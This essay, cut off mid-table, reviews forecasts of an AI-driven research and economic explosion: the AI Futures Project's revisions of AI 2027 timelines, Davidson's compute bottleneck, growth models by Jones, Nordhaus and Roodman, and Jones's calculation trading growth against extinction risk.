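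### Do scarce chips stop it?

Rho, the bottleneck parameter Davidson used for human tasks, can also represent the need for experiments. Suppose researchers and computing power matter equally, and AI multiplies the research workforce by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. With rho at 0, progress becomes ten times as fast, and adding more researchers always helps. With rho at −0.5, it becomes only 3.3 times as fast, and even an unlimited number of researchers couldn't make it more than four times as fast. People who agree about everything AI will be able to do can therefore still disagree about the explosion because they assume different values of rho.

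Past data can't easily settle the question, because the numbers of researchers and chips grew together and their effects are hard to separate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree because of weaknesses like this one, since empirical work so far has relied on flawed data and models.

The evidence from 2026 shows that AI research has sped up, but not whether chips will become a bottleneck. A 1.7-fold speed-up is well below the fourfold ceiling in the example, so it fits either value of rho. Cotra's November calculation assumed the milder value, under which tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. With rho at −0.5, it would take about 42 times as much. An independent measurement of how much labour AI was adding at Anthropic could therefore help distinguish the two values. But Cotra calculated the labour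 from the speed-up, so her figure of about ten can't be used to test the assumption behind it.

Developers could test it more directly by giving similar teams the same AI assistance but different amounts of computing power for experiments, then comparing how far each team improved an algorithm. If a team with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, Davidson's 65% would look too low. If it made hardly any progress, 100 million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experimental results.

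## The AI Futures forecasts: do model corrections outlast new data?

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also rely on Davidson's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. But the group extrapolates from what AI systems can already do, rather than using the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI needs. A few months of new measurements can therefore show that a forecast was wrong.

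In December 2025 the group corrected a mistake by replacing the model behind its scenario *AI 2027*. With median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The later date didn't last, and less than a year after the change all the forecasters thought that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

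In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They didn't expect every detail to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland told Filan that any specific guess about an AI's goals was unlikely to be right. The group published its numerical forecasts in separate appendices.

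The main milestone in the timelines forecast was the superhuman coder, an AI that would get as much done as a company's programmers if they were all as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster, and had 30 copies each. The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's time-horizon trend until AI could handle tasks long enough to meet that standard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can do one-hour tasks and a superhuman coder must do tasks that take a year of work, or about 2,000 hours. Task length must then double 11 times. If each doubling takes five months, the superhuman coder arrives in about 55 months.

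The forecasters thought the doublings might well get faster even without AI's help. They argued that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length, which can't happen if the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 11 doublings take about 34 months.

The model then included the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, on the assumption that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the superhuman coder made research four times as fast, the halfway AI would make it twice as fast.

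With every parameter set to its median, this version gave January 2027 if the doublings got faster and September 2028 if they didn't. The second version, which also used results from other benchmarks, had a median of December 2028.

Kokotajlo's dates mostly came before the model. The group had nearly finished the scenario when METR published its time-horizon graph, and one of the group's stated reasons for publishing a model was to justify the scenario's timelines. Kokotajlo had moved his date in February, from 2027 to 2028.

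The model had more influence on Lifland. He says early versions gave earlier dates than he expected, and he moved his forecast partly for that reason. AI systems had also done better than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. By April 2025, his median forecast for AGI had moved from 2035 to 2031.

### What titotal's critique changed

titotal's critique appeared in June 2025. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of it was about the assumption that doublings get faster, and the odd growth curve this produced.

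In the invented example, the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the total can never exceed 50 months, however many doublings AI needs. An AI that could only do one-second tasks would need about 23 doublings to reach a year of work, which would take about 45 months. That is only 11 months longer than it would take an AI that started with one-hour tasks. So the assumption can give an early date almost regardless of how capable AI is today.

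titotal also wanted the model to fit past data closely. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the scrutiny but thought titotal's standard was too strict in several places. It also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title.

The forecasters replied that even a flawed model was worth publishing, because it made their reasoning visible and let other people criticise and improve it. The critique supports that argument, since titotal couldn't have tested an unpublished hunch in the same way.

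It is harder to say whether the critique led to the December rewrite. Lifland released an updated model on 8 June, eleven days before the critique came out. But titotal had been in touch with the group, and Lifland checked the article for errors before publication. titotal thought the update addressed some of the objections but not most of them. In July Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

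The critique may well have contributed to those summer corrections. It probably had less influence on the December model, which still assumes by default that doublings get faster. The largest part of the December delay came from how the model handled AI's help with research.

### Five years, cause by cause

The December model from the AI Futures Project has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The group calls such an AI an automated coder, which is a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder because it doesn't have to be as efficient. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Human researchers are then obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

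In the old model, software progress depended only on labour, so a huge number of AI programmers could speed it up enormously. In the new model, it also depends on the supply of chips for experiments, the limit that worried Davidson.

The forecasters split the five-year delay, from January 2027 to December 2031, as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI helps less with research before it reaches the superhuman coder | 2 years |
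| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly than the group had projected | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The first row includes both the hidden assumption that software never gets harder to improve and a bug in how the code calculated AI's help between the systems of 2025 and the superhuman coder. The bug explains only half of the difference in that early help, and the rest came from the forecasters' choice of a more optimistic way to fill in the values. The forecasters didn't say how much of the two years came from the hidden assumption, but the bug probably added no more than about a year.

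The forecasters wrote that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had. Their breakdown supports this, since the first two rows, both changes to the model, account for three of the five years. They attributed only about 0.6 years to time horizons growing more slowly than predicted. That figure used the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time and left out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level, so the new evidence may have justified an even smaller delay.

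The total delay depends on the starting point. Measured from the old model's September 2028 date, it is three and a quarter years. The forecasters preferred the five-year comparison because the new model's median parameters also make doublings get faster.

The new model also made a very fast takeoff less likely. Under the old model's median parameters, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% more time if research taste is the only thing that improves. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take a little over three months at the old rate and more than two years at the new one. The new model's takeoffs are faster than that because it also includes growth in computing power. In 38% of its runs, improvements in taste alone were enough to make each doubling faster than the last.

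### Following the model and hedging against it

In December 2025, Kokotajlo followed the model over his intuition, keeping its median but widening the range on both sides. He did this even though he thought his intuition had worked well for a decade. He had based an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, almost entirely on it.

Kokotajlo also expected to revise his forecast again. He had private information that favoured shorter timelines, and he planned to reconsider in one to three months, when more was available. Under the rule that troubled Carlsmith, a forecaster who expects on average to move earlier should already have done so. Kokotajlo may have thought that a small move earlier was likely and a large move later was possible, which would be consistent with the rule. By April, his forecast was about a year and a half earlier than before.

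Lifland trusted the model less. With his parameters, it predicted an automated coder in late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid 2032 because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress.

He had done the same with the first model, forecasting the superhuman coder for 2030 although the model's output was December 2028. In December 2025 he wrote that he now thought 2030 looked "more right". The hidden assumption and the bug were the kind of unknown mistakes he had allowed for. But no superhuman coder had arrived by then, so he was judging his 2030 forecast mainly by a second model.

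Lifland's AGI median was 2035 before the first model helped move it to 2031. It returned to 2035 in November 2025, and he credited the new model's early results. New evidence contributed to both changes, but it looks as though modelling moved his median earlier and better modelling then moved it back. Comparing only his first and last medians would hide the effect of both models.

### Why the dates moved back in April

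In April 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts for full coding automation forward again. These are the two men's all-things-considered medians:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Before the April 2026 update (automated coder) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 (automated coder) | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 (automated coder) | November 2027 | January 2030 |

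The first row uses a slightly harder milestone, so the move later in 2025 was somewhat larger than the table suggests.

The April change came mainly from data. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements, which showed a faster trend, and the group added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both men had thought that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to four months and Lifland lowered his to four and a half.

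In December Kokotajlo had seen the faster growth since 2024 but expected it to slow. He thought companies had got a temporary boost by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Once it took up most of their training compute, they would no longer be able to expand it so quickly. The new measurements showed no sign of a slowdown.

Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need probably had a smaller effect. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland reported rerunning the model with some of Kokotajlo's parameters replaced by his own. Raising the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months delayed the automated coder by four months. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years delayed it by another 14 months.

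If these effects scale evenly, which is only roughly true, going from 5.5 to 4 months made Kokotajlo's date about a year earlier, and cutting the required horizon from three years to one made it about three months earlier.

Lifland's second change also shows that faster doublings make the forecast less sensitive to a wrong guess about what horizon is enough. A horizon 125 times as long requires about seven more doublings, which would take 31 months at four and a half months each. In the model they took 14 months, because the later doublings are so short. But this also makes the date depend more on the assumption that doublings get faster, which titotal attacked. In December, Kokotajlo found that a steady trend delayed his date by five years, to 2034, if he kept his other parameters. With a four-month doubling time, even a steady trend gave 2030.

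In August 2026 Lifland's date was still roughly two years later than Kokotajlo's. Both men had moved their dates in the same direction by similar amounts in response to news, but they still disagreed about guesses such as the required horizon. Lifland suspected that their "vibes" also differed, with Kokotajlo expecting coding agents to reach the milestone in 2027 or 2028 and Lifland expecting them to take longer.

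### Three ways to reach one date

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The other uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

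Kokotajlo had already written in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift if there were enough data. In April, when a reader asked what might change the forecasts next, the AI Futures Project named uplift and revenue. These statements make it less likely that the group chose the new methods because it liked the results.

The forecasters also published a simple version of the uplift method. They assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

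Changing one number at a time shows which guesses matter most:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

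The low uplift values come from a METR study that found gains of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The value of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees, who may have overestimated how much AI helped them. The choice between these estimates of the current speed-up moves the date by more than two and a half years, even though the speed-up sounds like the easiest of the three numbers to measure.

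The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift appeared to rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but some of that growth could come from comparing different groups and different kinds of average. According to the AI Futures Project, the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher.

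In the full model, all three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. This struck Kokotajlo because he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied. The group acknowledged in a footnote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing parameters. They had tried to choose them before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift parameters. This is a reasonable way to reduce the bias, and few modellers discuss the problem so openly.

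But even if nobody was biased, the three methods were less independent than their agreement suggested. Each estimated how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the same model then calculated how quickly developers would reach that amount. An error in that model would shift all three dates in the same direction.

Kokotajlo also checked his forecast against the *AI 2027* scenario. In August the group estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because of this comparison. The range depends on which predictions the group counts and how it averages them. It also leaves out qualitative misses, such as the scenario's prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026.

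The August update changed the evidence behind the forecasts more than the forecast dates. The forecasters said they were somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070.

### The surprise in November

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic contradicted the part of the model that all three methods shared. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the group had used a different measure and judged reality to be behind the scenario, so both comparisons could have been right.

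The 1.7 combines a measurement with a guess. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, and adding that to 1 gives the 1.7. If AI accounted for only half, the figure would be about 1.45.

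Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. METR had largely ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but companies also use chips to test ideas. If he is right, the model's forecast of how much AI would help was less wrong than it seems, and progress could slow again when growth in the chip supply slows.

To get new dates, the forecasters kept only the runs of their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for an AI that could replace all human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of about 1.2 times in May, the median date moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of the runs they had first kept. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

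Relying heavily on the filtered runs is risky because very few of the model's runs had such a large speed-up by November. Those that did had unusual combinations of parameters, and the real speed-up may have had a cause that the model leaves out. The forecasters looked for the mistake but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the new modelling might contain errors.

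Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revision was in the right direction but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people should have updated months earlier, because AI companies had been describing the acceleration themselves. That criticism partly applies to the AI Futures Project, which noted in April that researchers it respected at AI companies expected automated research sooner than it did, but said it didn't put too much weight on their claims.

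### What was left of the correction

The largest part of the December delay came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. The November evidence challenged this part of the model most directly, because it suggests that AI was already helping much more than the corrected model predicted.

This doesn't justify returning to the old assumption, because software can get harder to improve even while AI speeds up the work, and a model that ignores this is still wrong. The forecasters also had to fix the bug. The new evidence casts more doubt on their other choice, to expect less help from AI systems that can do only some of the coding.

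Lifland's defense of his first hedge now also looks wrong. As recently as August, he repeated that 2030 looked better than the first model's December 2028. If an AI able to replace human researchers arrives in 2027, as he now expects, the first model will probably have been closer. He was right that it contained undiscovered mistakes. Those mistakes made AI's early help look larger, but that help seems to have grown faster than his corrected model allowed.

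The next correction may be harder to check against public data. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to build and test on people. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Forecasters may have to rely more on evidence from inside AI companies, where outsiders can't easily check whether AI or extra chips caused a speed-up.

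## Economists' growth models: must automation make growth explode?

The AI Futures Project expects an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Economists have modelled what automation on that scale could do to output, and their results range from growth of about 2% a year for most of this century to infinite income within decades. Economists also define "explosive" growth differently. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines it as world growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. The Yale economist William Nordhaus uses 20%.

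Since the 1950s, economists have mostly built models that settle into steady growth, so an explosive result goes against the field's habits. That makes economists a useful comparison group for the AI forecasters. Several of them got startling results, but only Davidson said plainly that he had changed his mind, and he moved towards trusting slower projections.

### How growth could run away

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which began at least 200 years ago. In their model, growth can explode if machines take over every research task, because new ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines produce more ideas.

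In a simplified version with invented numbers, the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year at first, and its growth rate doubles each time the stock quadruples. The first quadrupling takes 50 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years. Real income can't become infinite, but nothing in these equations stops the acceleration.

The loop works this way only if existing ideas make new ones easier to find. If good ideas become scarcer as researchers use them up, growth slows even when machines do all the research. The chapter compares research to fishing, and says AI might be better at fishing but wouldn't change "what is in the pond". Physical limits could also hold growth back. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much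 better they can get.

Aghion and colleagues didn't say what they had expected to find. They called a few side results surprising, such as the finding that automation acts like a boost to labour while spreading machines more thinly, but they didn't report changing their minds about runaway growth. The economist Philip Trammell later found a mistake in their proof that growth can explode before automation is complete, and supplied a correct proof. The conclusion survived, but it requires tasks to be easier to substitute for one another than Aghion and colleagues think likely.

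### Making 2% or 90% of the economy infinitely productive

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, unlimited amounts of one task can make up for a shortage of the others. Below 1, every task is a potential bottleneck, or "weak link".

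In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output rises if some tasks become infinitely productive and nothing else changes. The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. One divided by output is then a sum with one term for each task, and each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive leaves 98% of the sum and raises output by about 2% (1/0.98). If tasks worth 90% of GDP become infinitely productive, 10% of the sum remains and output rises tenfold.

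For other elasticities, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where *s* is the share of GDP and σ is the elasticity:

| Share of GDP made infinitely productive | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 | Elasticity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% (software) | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more | No limit |
| One third (cognitive work) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much | No limit |
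| 90% | 2.7 times as much | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much | No limit |

An AI that did all cognitive work perfectly and for free would add 19% to output or more than triple it, depending on a number that economists can't measure directly.

In the table, the same people and machines stay on the remaining tasks. If the people whose tasks were automated could move to those tasks and do them equally well, as Davidson's takeoff formula allows, automating 90% of tasks at an elasticity of 0.5 would raise output a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

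The quantity *s* is also a share of spending, so it can shrink as a product gets cheaper. Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0% now, even though chips improved enormously. Jones and Tonetti take this as evidence that the elasticity is below 1, since otherwise people would have spent a growing share on computers as they became cheaper and more useful.

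### The last few tasks

With an elasticity below 1, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do some tasks, such as running a kindergarten or comforting a patient with dementia, output can rise a great deal but not without limit. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in 95% of the economy multiplies output by only 3.6. Growth then falls to 0.5% a year, their figure for how fast people get better at the remaining 5%.

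In the intermediate case, people always do some tasks, but their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero. Whether growth explodes then depends on how strongly output feeds back into new ideas and more machines. Jones and Tonetti summarise this feedback in one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. They get 0.95 when they fit the model to US business since 1950 and 2.06 for the computer industry. Even 0.95 implies that growth would eventually reach 19% a year, although this would take centuries.

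### Nordhaus: a surprise, then six tests

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found explosive growth in a simpler model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. Because it also helps to produce more of itself, growth rises without limit. In his example, with an elasticity of 1.25, technology improving by 10% a year and a constant number of workers, growth still takes about 70 years to explode.

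He found this "so surprising" that he ran a simulation to check it. Then he looked for signs of it in US data. Four of his six tests were negative or ambiguous. Productivity, for instance, had grown only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. The other two were weakly positive, because capital was taking a larger share of income and information technology a larger share of capital. When he extended those two trends, growth took a century or more to reach 20%. The version he published in 2021 has seven tests, and readers in the discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* count five failures.

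Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". His model's result surprised him, but he recorded no change of belief, and his tests gave him a reason not to change it. The tests are weaker evidence about a sudden break because they extend old trends. Nordhaus gave no probability of a singularity, but one reader guessed that he would put the chance of one before 2100 at 10% or less.

His most important test, whether the elasticity between capital and labour is above 1, was the ambiguous one, because he couldn't reliably distinguish the elasticity from 1. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, but for the elasticity between tasks. When a machine takes over a task, capital replaces labour completely in that task, even though the economy still needs the task. The elasticity between capital and labour should therefore be higher than the elasticity between tasks, so both numbers could be right.

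### Roodman's infinity and Davidson's change of mind

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted an equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE rather than modeling tasks. Over that period, the economy has tended to grow faster as it got larger, and a smooth curve with this pattern reaches infinity on a definite date. Roodman hoped that adding random shocks, such as plagues and wars, would make infinity possible but not inevitable. But when he ran the fitted model forward from output in 2019, the chance of never exploding was 1 in 10^69, and the median date for infinity was 2047, give or take 16 years.

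Roodman didn't believe the date the model predicted. The model's estimates of economic growth were too low for the nineteenth century and too high for the years since 1990. He also recalled a 1960 projection, apparently tongue in cheek, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman doubted that he had "gained much perspicacity". But he wrote that he had come to appreciate that a system is inherently unstable if it grows faster as it gets larger. He also wrote that he better understood why Open Philanthropy, where he worked, took such a wide range of futures seriously. He described a change in how he thought about the future but gave no probability from before or after it. His 2026 version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), has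 the same median of 2047.

Davidson was studying explosive growth for the same employer, Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how soon AI could raise growth to 20–30% a year. Cotra's draft gave about an 80% chance of such growth by 2100. Davidson initially thought Roodman's model deserved more weight over the long run than standard forecasts, because it explained technological progress and used far more history, but in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* he wrote, "I no longer see things this way".

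Another family of growth models had changed Davidson's mind. Roodman's model works as if more output leads to more people, who then have more ideas. That was roughly true for most of history, but since about 1880 people in richer countries have had fewer children. Models that allow for this can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. Davidson decided to trust their slower projections by default.

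Davidson also compared the model's prediction for 2020, 7% growth, with actual growth in the richest economies, which was about 2%. In the model, the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes about 3.5 times as large, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. Starting from 7% therefore skips the slowest doublings. The model's median date for 30% growth was 2043. When Davidson started it from 2% instead, the date moved to about 2110. Starting from the world average of 3.5% moved it to about 2075.

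This is the best-documented change of mind involving the economists' models, because Davidson described his old view, his new one and his reasons for changing. But he never thought the new view ruled out an explosion. AI could restore the old feedback, since extra output can pay for more AI "workers" even if it no longer leads to more children. Roodman's model couldn't be used to predict when that would happen, because it assumes the feedback is already working. So Davidson turned to a different question, when AI could do the work of people, and later built a takeoff model to try to answer it.

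### How slow is a slow explosion?

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to seventy years of US data before using it to simulate the future. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the US would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

They then ran the model forward in two ways:

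| | If AI continues the past | If all machines improve as fast as computers have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Both versions use an elasticity of 0.3, so weak links alone can't explain the difference. Most of it comes from how fast machines improve.

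The first version also depends on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti, who asked it, call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of machines' advantage in US business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. If nothing else changed, their approximate formula would then give eventual growth of about 1.3% a year instead of 19%.

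The estimates have changed with each draft, but Jones's stated belief has not. The abstract that Marginal Revolution posted in February put machines' advantage at five points or more. By May, growth in the faster version reached 13% in 2040. In slides for an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), when the project was still in progress, Jones wrote that AI would change the world between 2015 and 2045 "much more" than the internet had between 1990 and 2020. He repeated this word for word in May 2026, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), where he concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly".

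He and his co-authors had already argued in 2019 that bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. The new model quantified that view. Its agreement with his earlier position therefore adds little evidence, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### Why the same model divides people

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints. Economists have a good argument from history. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that few people in 1970 would have predicted that computing power could become 100 million times cheaper while the US economy kept growing at 2%.

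People who expect explosive growth can accept that history and still think AI is different, because earlier machines always left people with something essential to do. Nordhaus, though sceptical that a singularity is near, illustrates the difference with pilots. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit altogether. The fall in computers' share of income shows that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but it is much weaker evidence about how soon machines could do the remaining ones.

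I think the real disagreement is about when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than double Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation earlier than Jones is "willing to imagine". Davidson, who came to worry less about the last 10% of tasks, expects AI that can do most research to help automate the rest. Jones and Tonetti include that feedback too, but they base its strength on past automation. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to get from completing a famous desert race in 2005 to where they are today.

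So someone who expects robots and AI to master nearly every task by 2035 should expect very fast growth soon afterwards, even with a low elasticity. But if they think the last tasks will take until 2100, they should expect decades of modest growth, even if AI soon does most office work perfectly.

### What growth in 2025 and 2026 can show

In May 2026 Jones still described US growth as 2% a year and said 150 years of automation had not sped it up. This counts against the idea that the whole economy already behaves like the computer industry, because growth in the faster version of his model starts at more than 4%. It doesn't rule out the economy switching to the faster path later.

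The slower version is almost impossible to test with one or two years of data. Growth rises from 2.0% to 2.5% over about fifty years, an average of 0.01 percentage points a year, and a change that small can't be seen in GDP statistics. Jones and Tonetti also found that the future with full automation and the one with permanent human tasks look the same for the next 75 years. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with either an eventual explosion or eventual stagnation.

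Large gains in a small industry also barely raise GDP. Jones reported in October 2025 that AI had made software development 25% more productive. If that raised the whole software industry's output by 25%, GDP would rise by only about 0.4% at an elasticity of 0.5. The faster AI research that METR found at Anthropic could be real without affecting national growth.

AI could be contributing to growth even if growth stays steady. Jones suggests that earlier inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, since new ideas seem to get harder to find. If AI is doing the same now, growth of 2% could be partly due to AI. To measure AI's contribution, economists would have to estimate what growth would have been without it.

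National data could settle some narrower disputes within a decade. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculate about 0.7. After ten years, the two forecasts would differ by roughly 6% of output.

The share of income that goes to computers may be more informative about the elasticity. If it rose for many years while computing kept getting cheaper, that would be evidence against weak links. A short rise would be harder to interpret, because a boom in building data centres could also cause one.

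## Jones on growth and extinction: does the surprise survive other assumptions?

Jones's models of how AI could speed up economic growth leave out the chance that it kills everyone. In 2023 he roughly calculated how much of that risk faster growth could justify. The result surprised him, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. Under a common assumption about how people value money, his calculation implied that a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 40 years of very fast growth.

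Adding medicine to the model produced a second surprise. Cautious people would accept only a few per cent risk of extinction for higher incomes, but 25% or more if AI also halved death rates. Both results come from short calculations, so it is fairly easy to see which assumptions they depend on.

### When to switch it off

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that chooses the number of years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* and brings a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. When the society switches the AI off, growth stops, and any survivors keep their new standard of living forever. Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once to keep the mathematics simple.

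Write *u*(*c*) for the utility of consuming *c*, and count death as zero. The society picks the *T* that maximises its chance of survival times the utility of the survivors:

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Here *c*₀ is consumption today. One more year of AI adds *g* × *c* to consumption, and each extra dollar is worth *u*′(*c*), the marginal utility. The same year brings a probability δ of losing *u*(*c*) altogether. The society should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal, which happens when

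*g*/δ = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Economists estimate it from the value of a statistical life, the sum a society pays to prevent one expected death. In the US this is about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Population size and the discount rate drop out of the equation because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

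Jones tries growth of 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and an extinction risk of 1% a year, so the ratio of growth to risk, *g*/δ, is 10. A year of life is worth 6 times a year's consumption at first, which is less than 10, so the society turns the AI on. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, and they turn the AI off when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption.

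Under log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption relative to today's. This value has to rise by 4, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, which confirms the paper's figures.

If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so the society never turns the AI on. At a risk of 1% a year, it would have run the AI for 40 years. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

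The famous one in three is therefore not a measure of how much danger people with log utility will tolerate. Repeating the calculation with other yearly risks gives very different totals:

| Yearly risk | Total risk, gamma 1 (log utility) | Total risk, gamma 2 | Total risk, gamma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
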